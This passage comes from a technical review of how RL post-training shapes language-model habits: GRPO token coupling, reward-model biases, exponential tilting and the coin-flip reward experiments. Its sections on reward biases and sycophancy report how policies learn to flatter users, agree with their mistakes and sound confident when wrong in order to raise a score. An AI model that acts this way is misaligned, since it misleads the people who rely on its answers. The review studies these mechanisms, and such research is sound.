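$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big( A_j\, \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, \langle g_j, g_k \rangle \Big)$$

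The first term is the token's own contribution, which always has the sign of its advantage. The second, the coupling term, adds up the effects of every other token in the batch. If two tokens have similar gradients, an update that raises or lowers the probability of one does the same to the other. The probability of a token in a correct response can therefore fall if tokens with similar gradients appear in enough wrong responses.

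Cheng and colleagues then asked which pairs of tokens affect each other noticeably. The full calculation is expensive, so they used only the gradient of the network's final layer, which turns the internal state $h$ at each position into raw scores. There the coupling is the product of two factors. One is the similarity of the two internal states. The other compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions, and for two occurrences of the same token, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, it is $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$:

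$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k \rangle\,(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$$

The final layer has one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, so every "therefore" in the batch updates the same weights. The update is larger when the model was less sure of the token. If both occurrences had a probability of 0.1, the second factor is 0.81, and if both had 0.99, it is 0.0001. For a single pair of different tokens, this factor is usually close to zero. Coupling should therefore be strongest between identical tokens that the model wrote with low confidence in similar contexts.

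Cheng and colleagues tested the prediction by leaving chosen tokens out of an update and checking how the probability of another token changed. Random tokens had no consistent effect, and including them would have raised the other token's probability about 50% of the time. The figure was about 75% when the omitted tokens were identical to the other token and the model had been unsure of them. It was almost the same whether the researchers updated the full network or only the final layer. They used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimiser, depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients and would have hidden differences in strength. So the coupling is real, but the test doesn't measure how strong it is in a normal training run.

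Token flipping, in which a token's probability moves against its advantage, doesn't by itself show that the batch distinguishes better tokens from worse ones. The combined effect of hundreds of thousands of other tokens can easily outweigh a token's own contribution to the update. Even if that combined effect were random, about half of the tokens would flip. Cheng and colleagues therefore needed separate evidence that the tokens whose probability rises are the better ones.

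### Covariance and mere presence

Their cancellation hypothesis is that the pushes on tokens common to good and bad responses cancel, while tokens more specific to good responses keep theirs. Take any direction $u$ in which training could move the parameters, such as the one that makes a particular phrase more likely. Let $m_i$ measure how far raising the probability of response $i$ would move the parameters along $u$. With $G$ responses in the group, the net movement along $u$ is proportional to

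$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i\,(m_i - \bar{m})$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m_i$ over the group. Subtracting it doesn't change the sum, because the advantages sum to zero. The sum is $G$ times the covariance between advantage and $m_i$. If good and bad responses pull equally along a direction, the update doesn't move in that direction, even if the pull is strong.

$m_i$ differs from a count of how often a phrase appears in good and bad responses because it also includes the downward push from a response that could have used the phrase at some point but wrote something else. Suppose a model writes twenty responses, and ten of them find the right method early on. Eight of those ten succeed, as do two of the others, so the advantages are +1 for successes and −1 for failures. On finding the method, the model writes "Great!" half the time, with no effect on what follows. Four of the five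 responses with the word succeed, as do four of the five that found the method but didn't write it. "Great!" is therefore in four of the ten successes and only one of the ten failures, so judging by word counts alone, training would seem to favour it. But the five responses with the word push it up by 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5, and the other five that found the method push it down by the same amount, so the net push is zero.

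A phrase can therefore be a sign of a good response without training making it more likely. Because of coupling, a phrase can also become more likely without being a sign of a good response. For example, the word "so" may open an empty sentence in one place and introduce a sound conclusion in another. Both uses share the same output weights, so if the model's internal states are similar in the two places, rightly reinforcing the second use also reinforces the first. The cancellation hypothesis thus allows useless text to become more common, though Cheng and colleagues did not look for examples.

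They also use the hypothesis to explain why GRPO's updates aren't noisier. The squared size of the update from one prompt contains a term for each pair of responses, equal to the product of their advantages times the overlap of their gradients. If every pair overlapped by the same positive amount $c$, these terms would add up to $-c\sum_i \hat{A}_i^2$, which would reduce the squared size by $8c$ in the eight-response example. But positive overlap can't be the general rule under exact on-policy sampling, because the average gradient of a response's log-probability is then zero, and so is the average overlap between two independent responses to the same prompt. Their gradients overlap positively where the sampled choices match and negatively where they differ.

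Overlap may still be large in the batches that developers use. *SALT* (2026) reports that gradients within a group cancel strongly, but treats this as waste. The number of effectively independent signals levelled off as groups got larger, so sampling more responses does not necessarily increase learning.

### Does the comparison favour better tokens?

Cheng and colleagues tried to answer this in two ways. First, they took one saved model and one batch, and updated the model on either the whole batch or only the successes. With only the successes, the largest share of the increase in log-probability went to template and formatting tokens, such as symbols and determiners. With the whole batch, the increase shifted towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

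This result is the closest their work comes to artifacts, and it fits the idea that failures hold back surface patterns. The comparison shows that failures remove a lot of accidental reinforcement from a batch of realistic size. It doesn't show that training on successes favours formatting in the long run. If the current model writes the responses, the two updates point in the same direction on average for any one prompt. The difference appeared on the same responses used for the update, and a step on a few responses tends to raise the probability of most of what is in them.

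Second, they estimated how much individual tokens affected the success rate. For each sampled token, they had the model finish the response 256 times from just after the token and 256 times from just before it, and compared the success rates. When starting from just before the token, the model sometimes chose that same token again, so they divided the difference by one minus the token's probability. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.5 and the success rates are 60% after it and 55% before it, the success rate is ten percentage points higher with that token than with the alternatives.

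On average, tokens that GRPO had made more likely were worth more than tokens it had made less likely, in both correct and incorrect responses. The gap was largest when Cheng and colleagues restricted the comparison to roughly the 40% of positions where the model was least certain, and it grew with larger batches or more responses per prompt. This is better evidence of sorting than the token types, because it measures an effect on success. But they report the gap in thousandths of the reward, so the sorting in any one step is weak. The gap also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the responses in a group failed or nearly all succeeded.

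### Two changes to how batches are built

If comparing good and bad responses cancels incidental features, training should work less well when successes and failures are in separate updates. Developers usually collect a large batch of responses, split it at random into smaller ones, and update the model after each, so responses to the same prompt can end up in different updates. A later update can't fully make up for the missing responses, because the model has already changed. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately put successes and failures into separate small batches, performance dropped substantially.

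They then tried two changes in the other direction. One keeps all the responses to a prompt in the same small batch. The other delays each update until both successes and failures are well represented, and discards some responses to achieve this balance. The table gives average scores in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Prompts kept together | Balanced outcomes | Both changes |
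|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Each change raised every model's average score, and the two together raised it most. With both changes, however, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 24.2 to 23.0 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. The biggest gain, 7.2 points, came on the model whose ordinary GRPO run had collapsed during training, so some of the benefit probably came from stability. Steadier updates would help even if they did nothing to separate useful tokens from filler, so these scores are better evidence that the changes work than of why they work.

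### Credit through the backward pass

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a second account of how one reward could give different tokens different credit. While Cheng and colleagues look at interactions across a batch, this paper looks at what happens inside the network during the backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change.

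A language model uses attention, a mechanism that lets the calculation at each position draw on the internal states at earlier positions. In the backward pass, signals from later tokens therefore travel back to the states that influenced them. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-probability of token $t$, $h_t$ the network's internal state there, and $J$ the matrix that describes how a small change in that state would alter the next one. Asadulaev and colleagues write the signal that arrives at position $t$ as

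$$\hat{\lambda}_t = \hat{A}_t\, \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + J^{\top} \hat{\lambda}_{t+1}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is the same at every position, but $\hat{\lambda}_t$ isn't, because some states influence the later text more than others.

In an idealised model used for comparison, every step from the first choice to the reward is smooth, so a slight change in a choice slightly changes the reward. The backward signal is then, on average, the value gradient, which is the direction in which changing the current state would most increase the expected reward. A value network learns to estimate the expected reward itself, and the backward signal provides some of the same information without needing that network.

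Real models pick tokens from a fixed list, and no gradient passes through that choice. Asadulaev and colleagues derive a limit on how much of the signal is lost at each step, proportional to $\sqrt{H_t / \log |V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. When the model is almost certain of the next token, little of the signal is lost. The approximation is worst when several continuations are plausible, and Cheng and colleagues' measurements show that GRPO separated good tokens from bad ones most clearly at those uncertain positions.

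The experiments used a much simpler task than mathematical reasoning. Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, saved at different stages of pretraining, and trained each to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The reward was the probability the model gave to the correct label. They used two quantities to predict how much each version would gain: the strength of the usable value-gradient signal, and how much better the model's best responses were than its average ones. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60. When they added the starting reward to the prediction, its correlation with the final reward was about 0.73.

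That gives some support to the formula as a guide to when reinforcement learning will help. But the set-up, which Asadulaev and colleagues call "partially toy-like", can't show how credit spreads through a long response, because the answer is a single token. The match with the value gradient also holds only on average. In one successful response, the signal travelling back from a filler phrase pushes earlier states towards making that phrase more likely, just as the signal from a useful step does. The backward pass alone therefore doesn't filter out incidental features. Cheng and colleagues used the same backward pass when they updated on successes alone, and the update mostly boosted template and formatting tokens.

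### What this predicts about habits

Neither account has been tested directly on the habits that prompted the dispute. Cheng and colleagues sorted tokens by grammatical type and measured accuracy, but did not count stock phrases, padding or flattery before and after training. A formatting token isn't necessarily an artifact, and stock phrases consist mostly of ordinary nouns and verbs, the types whose share rose in their comparison. Asadulaev and colleagues used a task in which responses could not vary in style.

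This view still leads to a different prediction from Karpathy's. In on-policy training with enough samples, a phrase that doesn't affect the reward should become more common in some runs and less common in others, and these changes should shrink as batches grow. If the phrase becomes steadily more common in run after run, either training departs from the view's assumptions in a consistent way or the phrase is associated with something that raises the score.

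## The view that the reward already prefers the unwanted feature

A phrase may become more common across training runs because it gets a higher score. Suppose a reward model gives slightly higher scores to responses that open by complimenting the user. Comparing good and bad responses doesn't cancel this advantage, because responses with the compliment score better on average. Training has worked as designed, and the fault is in the score. On this view, most unintended habits begin before the language model is updated, when raters choose between responses or when a reward model learns from their choices.

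### The policy that training aims at

For a single prompt, preference training usually maximises the penalised reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The derivation of DPO took the best policy for this objective as known: $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof that no other policy does as well. Solve the formula for the reward, as in DPO, and put the result in place of $r$ in the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

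$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. Researchers call $\pi^*$ an exponential tilt of the reference model. It depends only on that model, the reward and $\beta$, not on how training divides credit among tokens.

### One score as a sum of scores for separate concepts

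Developers usually want several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and honesty, but the reward is a single number. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat that number as though a set of classifiers had produced it, one for each concept. If $c_i(x,y)$ is the score for concept $i$ and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, the best policy becomes

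$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Some of the concepts may be ones that nobody meant to reward, such as flattery, but that happened to go along with the raters' choices. They enter the sum in the same way as honesty does, and the same factor of $1/\beta$ multiplies them.

This reading depends on the rewarded behaviours being statistically independent, which is probably not true of real reward models. If longer responses also tend to be more flattering, a reward for length alone will make flattery more common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, each of which carries some information about quality, and that flattery and expressed confidence are the features most likely to be tied to length. The sum is still a useful way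 to think about a reward, but one can't predict the change in each habit from its own term alone.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 5% of the reference model's responses, and raters choosing between two otherwise equal responses pick the one with the phrase 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the phrase then adds $\log(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$ to the score. If the phrase is independent of everything else that affects the score, the tilt multiplies its odds by $e^{0.096/\beta}$.

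| Penalty $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.1% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 26.4% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 86.5% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99.9% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains why such a change can look sudden. A rare behaviour overtakes a common one when the gap in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the initial odds against it. Here those odds are 19 to 1, and $\log 19 \approx 2.94$, so the phrase reaches half of all responses at a $\beta$ of about 0.033.

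These penalties are in a realistic range. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 for DPO and started PPO at 0.01. But reward models differ in the scale of their scores, and the table gives results for the best policy, which real training moves towards but usually stops well short of.

The 52.4% figure comes from an experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). Juzek and Ward had the pretrained and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue about 10,000 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts matched for topic and length, one with many of the words that the post-trained model used more often and one with few. They recruited 400 people,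 mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire as raters. In the 4,039 ratings they kept, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this slight could produce a large rise in the words, but the evidence for the preference is thin. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, and its estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. In the pairs where the abstract with more of the overused words contained "nuanced", the word that had risen most, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. That may be right, but then it's unclear why raters' preferences would have made the word so common.

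### Exact credit for a flawed score

Suppose the compliment adds 0.1 to a response's score, half of the responses contain it, and the rest of the score varies with a standard deviation of 1. Under uniform credit, the effect appears only in the comparison between responses with and without the compliment. After $n$ responses, the random error in that comparison is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 400 responses for the error to shrink to the size of the effect. A method that traced exactly 0.1 of the score to the compliment would reinforce it from the first response.

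The expected update to the compliment is the same whether training rewards the whole response or assigns exact credit to each part, so exact credit removes only noise. Both methods move the model toward the same exponential tilt. With less noise, developers can take larger training steps, so exact credit might spread the habit sooner.

Giving each part of a response exact credit for its effect on the score would still help with text that merely accompanies a high score. Whether it would help with a particular habit therefore depends on whether adding the feature raises the score when everything else stays the same.

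An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about how quickly a policy picks up such a bias. They trained a reward model to favour bold text and lists, then used it to train policies in several ways, including PPO and two versions of DPO. In standard DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses in advance. In the other version, the policy wrote new responses in each of three rounds. Both versions used the same number of queries to the reward model. After the first round, with 20,000 prompts, the policy was already about as biased as one trained with standard DPO on 60,000, and the later rounds made it more biased still. PPO also produced more bias than standard DPO. It estimates a separate advantage for each token, but it also trained on new responses and used a weaker penalty, so the finer credit may not have contributed to the difference.

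### Biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how much current reward models depend on features other than quality. Three of the five models they tested are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained the same way from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). When the paper was written, the Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how accurately reward models rank responses. The fourth model, from the Allen Institute for AI, also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

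They measured five biases:

- **Length.** The reward model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem. The correct answer averaged 171 words in one test and 477 in the other, after a language model had padded it.
- **Overconfidence.** They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often it beat an incorrect one.
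- **Sycophancy.** They took questions that the reward model got right on its own, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often it then chose the wrong answer.
- **Model style.** For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others. They then correlated this with the reward across 4,800 responses.
- **Answer order.** They listed the possible answers in the question, with the correct one either first or last, and compared the reward model's accuracy.

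| Reward model | Accuracy with concise and padded correct answers | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Sides with a mistaken user | Average correlation with model style | Gap between first and last place, school mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2%, 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 0.11 | 24.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9%, 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 0.09 | 7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3%, 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 0.12 | 4.4 |
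| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2%, 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 0.08 | 18.2 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5%, 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 0.10 | 37.2 |

Reward models can be biased for or against long responses. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but chose the correct answer 84% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models gave padded answers lower scores, and the Allen Institute's model lost 25 points of accuracy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the usual preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A policy trained with one of these newer models should therefore not be rewarded for padding its mathematics, so any padding would need a cause other than this length bias.

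The bias against hedging is more uniform. Fein and colleagues also compared incorrect answers with and without expressions of doubt on four datasets. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, the reward model more often gave the higher score to the answer that expressed no doubt. A policy can therefore raise its score by sounding sure when it is wrong.

The correlations with style are small on average, but for individual language models they reach 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses rank. The DeBERTa model favoured the last answer option, and the other four generally favoured the first.

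Fein and colleagues measured scores but did not train any policies on them. Their results show that the incentives exist, mostly in tasks with checkable answers, but not how strongly a trained policy would respond to them.

### From the raters' choices to the score

A reward model can also exaggerate the preferences in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on the same data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, raters chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two responses had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

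Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They showed the rewritten pairs to people and reward models. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time.

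Very little data can produce such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with a list from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two responses that differed only in whether they used a list, the model chose the one with the list 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. An imbalance in the data can therefore grow twice, first when the reward model learns from the comparisons and again when the policy moves towards the exponential tilt.

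### When preference training amplifies agreement

Agreement with a user's mistaken belief, a habit for which GPT-4o became known, is the case with the most complete theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the exponential tilt makes it more common. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with the user on a given prompt. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. The probability of agreement then changes by

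$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the increase is small when the model almost never agrees with the mistake.

When the penalty is strong, the condition depends on whether responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can make agreeing responses more common even if their average reward is lower. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and 1% score 3. Corrections have the higher average, 0.2 against 0.03. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 1.19 and $m_0$ is 1.22, so agreement becomes slightly rarer. At $\beta = 0.5$, $m_1$ is 5.02 and $m_0$ is 1.49, so agreement becomes more common.

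Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in reward to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, responses that agree get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of a rater preferring agreement to correction are positive. A simple majority isn't enough, since the average is slightly negative if raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

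To see how often real reward models prefer the unwanted feature, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts, and correction scored higher on the rest.

They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Larger values of $N$ made the chosen response more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. This is strong evidence that the score alone can produce the effect, because best-of-N selection never updates the model and so assigns no credit to any token. A version of the model trained with PPO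 was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the update.

### Does the flaw in the score come from coarse judgement?

Researchers who blame uniform credit can accept these findings and argue that the flawed score has a similar origin, because a rater gives a single verdict on two whole texts. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as a loss of information. Agreement with the user tends to accompany apparent quality, so a reward model trained only on the verdict can learn to reward agreement as though it were quality. In that case, credit is already misassigned at the comparison stage, before the language model is updated.

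Some of Zhang and colleagues' data supports this reply. They examined two datasets judged by GPT-4. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave an overall preference, and the preferred responses were 36% longer than the others. In UltraFeedback, it scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, and the preferred responses were only 13% longer. The two datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the judging method may not explain the whole difference. Scoring qualities separately also doesn't always prevent unwanted preferences, since one reward model that does this showed no preference for lists but chose bold text 98% of the time.

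*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further and claims that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That claim is too strong, because comparisons in which the agreeable response is clearly worse would help a reward model tell agreement from quality, provided that raters choose the better response. The confusion may also involve only a few features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a small number of human-interpretable features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets.

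The reply works best for features that raters don't care about but that happen to accompany what they like. If raters enjoy flattery, asking them to rate each sentence separately would only record that preference more precisely.

A flawed preference score also can't explain a habit that spreads when a program checks only the final answer. The program doesn't score style, so a phrase can raise the reward only by making a correct answer more likely. If a useless phrase still becomes more common, the cause must be chance, the update rule or the phrase's association with text that does help.

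## Whether artifacts arise from chance and from the update rule

Several research groups have tested whether a habit can grow even when it doesn't raise the reward, by rewarding a model's mathematics answers on a coin flip. No phrase can then raise the expected reward, so the ideal update, averaged over all possible responses, is zero. Any change must come from chance or from differences between the actual update and the ideal one, such as clipping and GRPO's division by response length.

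### How accidental pushes add up

Take a phrase that a model writes with probability $p$ and that has no effect on success. Each update moves its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, up or down by a small random amount. If the step size is $\eta$ and each update averages over $G$ responses, then after $N$ updates the total movement is typically about

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{N\,p(1-p)}{G}}$$

as long as $p$ hasn't changed much. With a step size of 0.1, groups of eight and 1,000 updates, a phrase that starts at 50% will typically end up somewhere between 36% and 64%.

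Quadrupling the group size halves this random movement, as does taking four times as many steps of a quarter the size. Either change narrows the range to 43–57% but requires four times as many responses. The useful learning stays the same because it is proportional to $\eta N$, which neither change alters.

If a phrase can occur in any answer, every response in the batch can influence how the update changes its probability. With 128 prompts and 16 responses to each, an update averages over 2,048 responses, and the same formula gives a range of only 49% to 51%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a habit that appears in all kinds of responses. It is a more plausible explanation for a quirk tied to a rare kind of prompt, because few responses contribute to each update.

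Small groups also distort the baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that GRPO learns only from groups with both successes and failures, and that these groups overstate the success rate on hard prompts and understate it on easy ones. This error changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt, but it doesn't push the model toward or away from a neutral phrase, because it is the same for responses with and without the phrase.

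### Why a common habit is hard to reverse

A reward for correctness does not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) examined how GRPO changes that division. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, all equally likely at the start, training concentrated the probability on one of them. Which output this was depended on chance differences in how often the model sampled each one.

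Once an option becomes rare, it seldom has a chance to recover. An option with a probability of 1% appears in 8% of groups of eight responses and 47% of groups of 64. An option with a probability of 0.1% appears in under 1% of groups of eight and about 6% of groups of 64. In the other groups, training has no example of the option to reinforce.

Common options can also gain without any luck. Suppose a model chooses among three words. It picks the first 50% of the time and the second 30%, and both always lead to success. It picks the third 20% of the time, and that word always leads to failure. The expected reward is 0.8, and the average push on each word's raw score is its probability times its advantage. That gives +0.10 for the first word, +0.06 for the second and −0.16 for the third. The first word gains more than the second only because the model already uses it more. If training followed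 these average pushes exactly, the two good words would have probabilities of about 78% and 21% by the time the bad one had fallen to 1%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of GRPO, where the correct option that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), however, concludes that GRPO on average preserves the ratios between correct answers, which change only through random drift. The analyses differ in how they translate an update into probabilities. In Rad and colleagues' model, a common option's raw score moves further because the model samples it more often, while in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* the log-ratio of two answers changes only with the difference between their scores. Neither analysis exactly fits a real network, in which all options share parameters.

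The usual penalty for departing from the reference model counteracts both kinds of change, because the best policy under that penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities between two equally rewarded phrases. Lochab and colleagues left the penalty out. They also found signs of narrowing in real models. When they changed GRPO to favour underrepresented correct answers, the variety of equations in those answers rose by up to 45%, although they measured the variety of solutions rather than wording.

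### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
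| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

GRPO measures rewards against the group, so if most of the answers rewarded by coin flip are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. So coin flips didn't work just because most of the rewarded answers were correct.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code in its answer and predicts the output without being able to run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses used code reasoning, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. When the researchers forced every response to begin by proposing Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. Other habits probably contributed too, since rewarding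 wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 even when responses containing Python earned no reward.

Spurious rewards seldom helped models from other families. Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its responses, but the habit was harmful. Forcing the model to begin with Python cut its accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%. Rewarding correct answers made the habit rarer. Shao and colleagues do not report a similar decline under random rewards, which contain no information that could discourage a bad habit.

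### How clipping can favour what is already common

Shao and colleagues use GRPO's clipping rule to explain how rewards assigned by coin flip could favour a particular habit. In their setup, the rule drops a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction. A token that starts at 1% stops gaining at 1.2% and stops falling at 0.8%. A token that starts at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so random rewards can always push it up but stop pushing it down at 72%. Over many coin flips, the common token therefore gains probability on average.

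They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Two of these allowed only one update per batch, so no probability could move far enough to trigger the rule. Over 650 training steps, none of the unclipped runs in the main comparison reproduced the rise in code reasoning. But other unclipped runs with different random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping caused the gains in accuracy. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also saw gains in models other than Qwen's mathematics models. The accuracy of a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed after the model's gradients exploded.

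They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is not decisive, because the ordinary signal has no consistent direction under random rewards. Its total effect therefore grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. If the whole correction pointed one way, a bias one-seventeenth the size of the ordinary signal would equal its total effect after about 300 updates. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

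Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that already answers most questions correctly. This could explain why strong models have steadier training runs, but not a gain in performance, because in their formula the pushes on correct answers under a coin-flip reward average to zero.

The two teams' results are compatible, however, on how habits grow. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it, so clipping may strengthen existing habits whether or not they improve accuracy.

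Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with other training methods on the same model. When rewards were random, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, a method that compares each response with the others in its group but doesn't clip. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one random seed and fell under another. In a simulated choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient had no such tendency. Like GRPO, RLOO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so uniform credit alone doesn't produce a systematic drift.

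### Did the model already know the test?

Much of the later criticism concerns the test scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's pretraining data contained MATH-500 problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems when shown the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tested newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and random rewards led to small and unstable changes at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the network's internal layers and attributes the gains in test scores to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers.

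The starting score may also have understated the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Much of the gain from coin flips may therefore reflect ability that the default prompt did not bring out. In the abstract of the February 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

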